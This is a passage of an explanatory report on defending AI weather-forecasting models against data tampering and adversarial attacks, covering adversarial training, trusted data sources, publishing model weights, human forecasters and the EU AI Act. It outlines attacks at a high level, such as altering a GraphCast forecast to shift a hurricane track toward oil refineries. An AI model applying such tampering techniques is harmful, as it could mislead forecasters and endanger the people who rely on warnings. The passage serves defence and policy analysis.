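Nobody appears to have published a test of adversarial training on a global AI weather model, so it is unknown how much the training would reduce accuracy. The closest results come from smaller forecasting models. Adversarial training of the German wind-power model cut its error under attack to about a sixth, but raised its error on clean data by about a fifth.

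A model may also resist only the kinds of attack it was trained on. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) describes a traffic forecaster trained on attacks affecting a target and its immediate neighbours in the road network. The researchers then extended the attack to places two or three links away. Adding a detector for physically implausible traffic helped more the further the attack reached, and at three links it lowered the average error by 6.2 compared with adversarial training alone. A weather model trained against changes to one satellite's data might likewise fail against changes to data from several.

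Some evidence suggests that a weather model can be less sensitive to tiny disturbances without being less accurate. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* reports that AI models lack the butterfly effect, the very fast growth of such disturbances seen in physics-based models. The study compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The 24-hour version reacted weakly to tiny disturbances, and its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. Disturbances in the one-hour version grew much more like those in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

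The proposed explanation is that training on coarse data lets a model learn how small-scale weather affects large-scale weather without picking up its fast-growing errors. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and may accumulate more errors of its own. But the study found the same pattern in a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere. If the explanation is right, developers might be able to make a model insensitive to some small changes with little downside.

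A model that reacts weakly to random disturbances can still be vulnerable to calculated ones. Very different kinds of AI weather model seem to lack the butterfly effect, yet the attack on GenCast worked. A random-noise test like the one in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) therefore can't show how well a model would withstand an attack.

### Delay AI forecasting, or add more layers of security?

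Imgrund and colleagues argue for delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless forecasters can fully trust the data sources. They think detection is unlikely to work, and no weather model yet has a proof that small input changes can't distort its forecasts. But they acknowledge that an attacker could secretly compromise a trusted source. If forecasters can't fully trust any source, this condition would delay large-scale use indefinitely.

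The forecasting centres ECMWF, NOAA and DWD already run AI models operationally. The case for delaying adoption is strongest where an AI model would replace a physics-based one, because the centre would lose a second forecast to compare with the AI model's. It is weaker where the AI model runs alongside the physics-based one, as at ECMWF.

Mahendran and colleagues prefer several layers of security. ECMWF already divides its data-centre network into zones, so that someone who breaks into one zone can't automatically reach the others. The researchers also recommend access controls, encrypted processing of satellite data, and monitoring of the model's inputs. They accept that a careful attacker might evade the monitoring, but argue that it still limits what the attacker can do.

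Deng and Luo cite a 2014 intrusion into NOAA's systems that disrupted satellite data used by forecasting models. They also show why a weather centre has to protect its forecasts as well as its inputs. In one example, they altered a finished GraphCast forecast before it reached the program that finds storm tracks, which moved Hurricane Maria's predicted track towards an area with many oil refineries. A detector that checked only GraphCast's inputs would have missed the change. A digital signature on the forecast file would expose it, provided that the tracking program checked the signature.

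The white paper's plan also includes red-teaming, in which a centre asks specialists to attack its system and report the weaknesses. Imgrund and colleagues want developers to test new models against attacks like theirs. Even if a test doesn't lead to a complete fix, it may help developers build a model that can only be fooled by larger changes, which are easier to detect.

Such tests can take little computing power. Deng and colleagues ran 500 steps of their FABLE attack on FourCastNet in under two minutes on a single graphics processor. But there is no standard set of attacks for comparing models, and testing a model alone leaves out quality control and assimilation. To include those steps, a centre's own red team could feed false readings into a copy of the entire system.

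### Should centres use only trusted data?

Imgrund and colleagues suggest that military, space and other safety-critical users should rely only on trusted, carefully checked observations. They expect this to reduce the risk but make forecasts less accurate. It would also give each remaining instrument more influence.

Suppose ten thermometers measure the same air, with the error variances from the first section (1 for the background and 4 for each thermometer). The centre then stops using five of them because it doesn't trust their owner.

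| Thermometers used | Typical error without tampering | Error added if one thermometer reads 4 °C too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 °C | 0.29 °C |
| 5 | 0.67 °C | 0.44 °C |

Dropping the distrusted owner's five thermometers from the ten makes ordinary analyses less accurate and increases the harm that one compromised thermometer among the rest can do. But if that owner made all five read 4 °C too high, an analysis using all ten would be 1.4 °C too warm. Excluding data therefore makes sense when one untrustworthy party controls a large share of it.

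If a European centre stopped using data from satellite operators it distrusts, the harm to its forecasts would depend heavily on which operators it excluded. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that centres assimilate, and Imgrund and colleagues count 49 contributing satellites from American agencies, 14 from European agencies and 3 from Chinese agencies. Losing the Chinese satellites would probably do much less damage than losing the American ones.

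A centre could instead keep all the data and make a second analysis without one country's satellites. If a storm appeared in only one of the two forecasts, forecasters would know it depended on that country's data. The data might still be right, since those satellites could have detected something the others missed. The second analysis would also take extra computing time every day.

### Should developers publish model weights?

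Deng and colleagues report that the developers of GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet, Aurora and Prithvi-WxC have released their models' weights. Keeping future weights secret would hinder attackers but not reliably stop them.

Secrecy would also make it harder for outside researchers to find weaknesses. Imgrund and colleagues could study GenCast because Google had published it, and they reported their findings to its developers. With full access to a model, researchers can try to prove that no input change below a certain size will distort its output, whereas testing from outside can show only that particular attacks failed.

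Mahendran and colleagues acknowledge that openness can help attackers but note that weather science generally treats it as a guiding principle. They add that in most cases an attacker would still have to breach a system to insert false data. That is a good reason to worry less about a lone hacker, but not about a state that operates its own satellites.

A centre could compromise by publishing each version of its model only after replacing it. Researchers could then study the models, but a new version fine-tuned from an old one would probably share many of its weaknesses. Weights that are already public can't be recalled, so secrecy would protect only models that differ substantially from the published ones.

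### Forecasters and the data chain

Human forecasters are most useful against crude attacks. They would probably question a forecast that put a city 25 °C above normal, and they can check an approaching storm against satellite images, radar and reports from the area. A storm that tampering has removed from the forecast is harder to notice because nothing prompts them to look for it. They may still see it in satellite images as it gets closer, but by then people may have lost days of preparation.

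Software that explains a model's forecasts could help. A saliency map, for instance, shows which points in the input most affected the forecast. If a predicted storm depended on an odd pattern in one satellite's data, a forecaster could ask for another check. But Mahendran and colleagues warn that a small change in the input can completely change an explanation while barely changing the forecast. They also warn that an attacker can change a forecast without changing its explanation. An explanation that looks normal is therefore weak evidence that the data is sound.

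The four scientists who warned about weather tampering in July 2026 want people to keep checking both the data and the forecasts, and everyone who handles the data to share responsibility for it. Station operators, national weather services and forecasting centres would each protect their own part of the chain and would tell the others, including the people who act on the forecast, about any problem they found.

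In the suspected Paris tampering, weather enthusiasts reported the strange readings to Météo-France. Under the scientists' proposal, the agency would then warn any centre that had received the readings. Each centre could check whether they had affected a forecast and tell its users. The proposal doesn't specify who would have the authority to withdraw a forecast, or how sure they would need to be. An attacker could also abuse the system by sending false warnings about accurate stations.

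### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its main security requirements on "high-risk" systems. Article 15(5) requires developers of these systems to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Article 14(4) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely and interpret its output correctly.

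The EU AI Act doesn't specifically regulate weather forecasting. Mahendran and colleagues explain that issuing weather warnings and advice is a matter for sovereign states. The Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their use, and weather forecasting is not a use it lists. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. However, a forecasting model that isn't high-risk doesn't fall under Article 15.

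Under the EU AI Act, a system that uses a weather forecast can be high-risk even if the forecasting model is not. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. If a grid operator used such a system and it relied on weather forecasts, the system's developer might have to consider what would happen if someone tampered with the forecasts.

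None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, amended the Act to delay them. The new date for those uses is 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the requirements start on 2 August 2028.

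In the meantime, a centre could adopt a voluntary code covering security and human oversight, as Mahendran and colleagues propose, but it would face no legal penalty for breaking the code. They also suggest external audits and openness about attempted attacks, which would help users tell whether a centre was keeping its promises.
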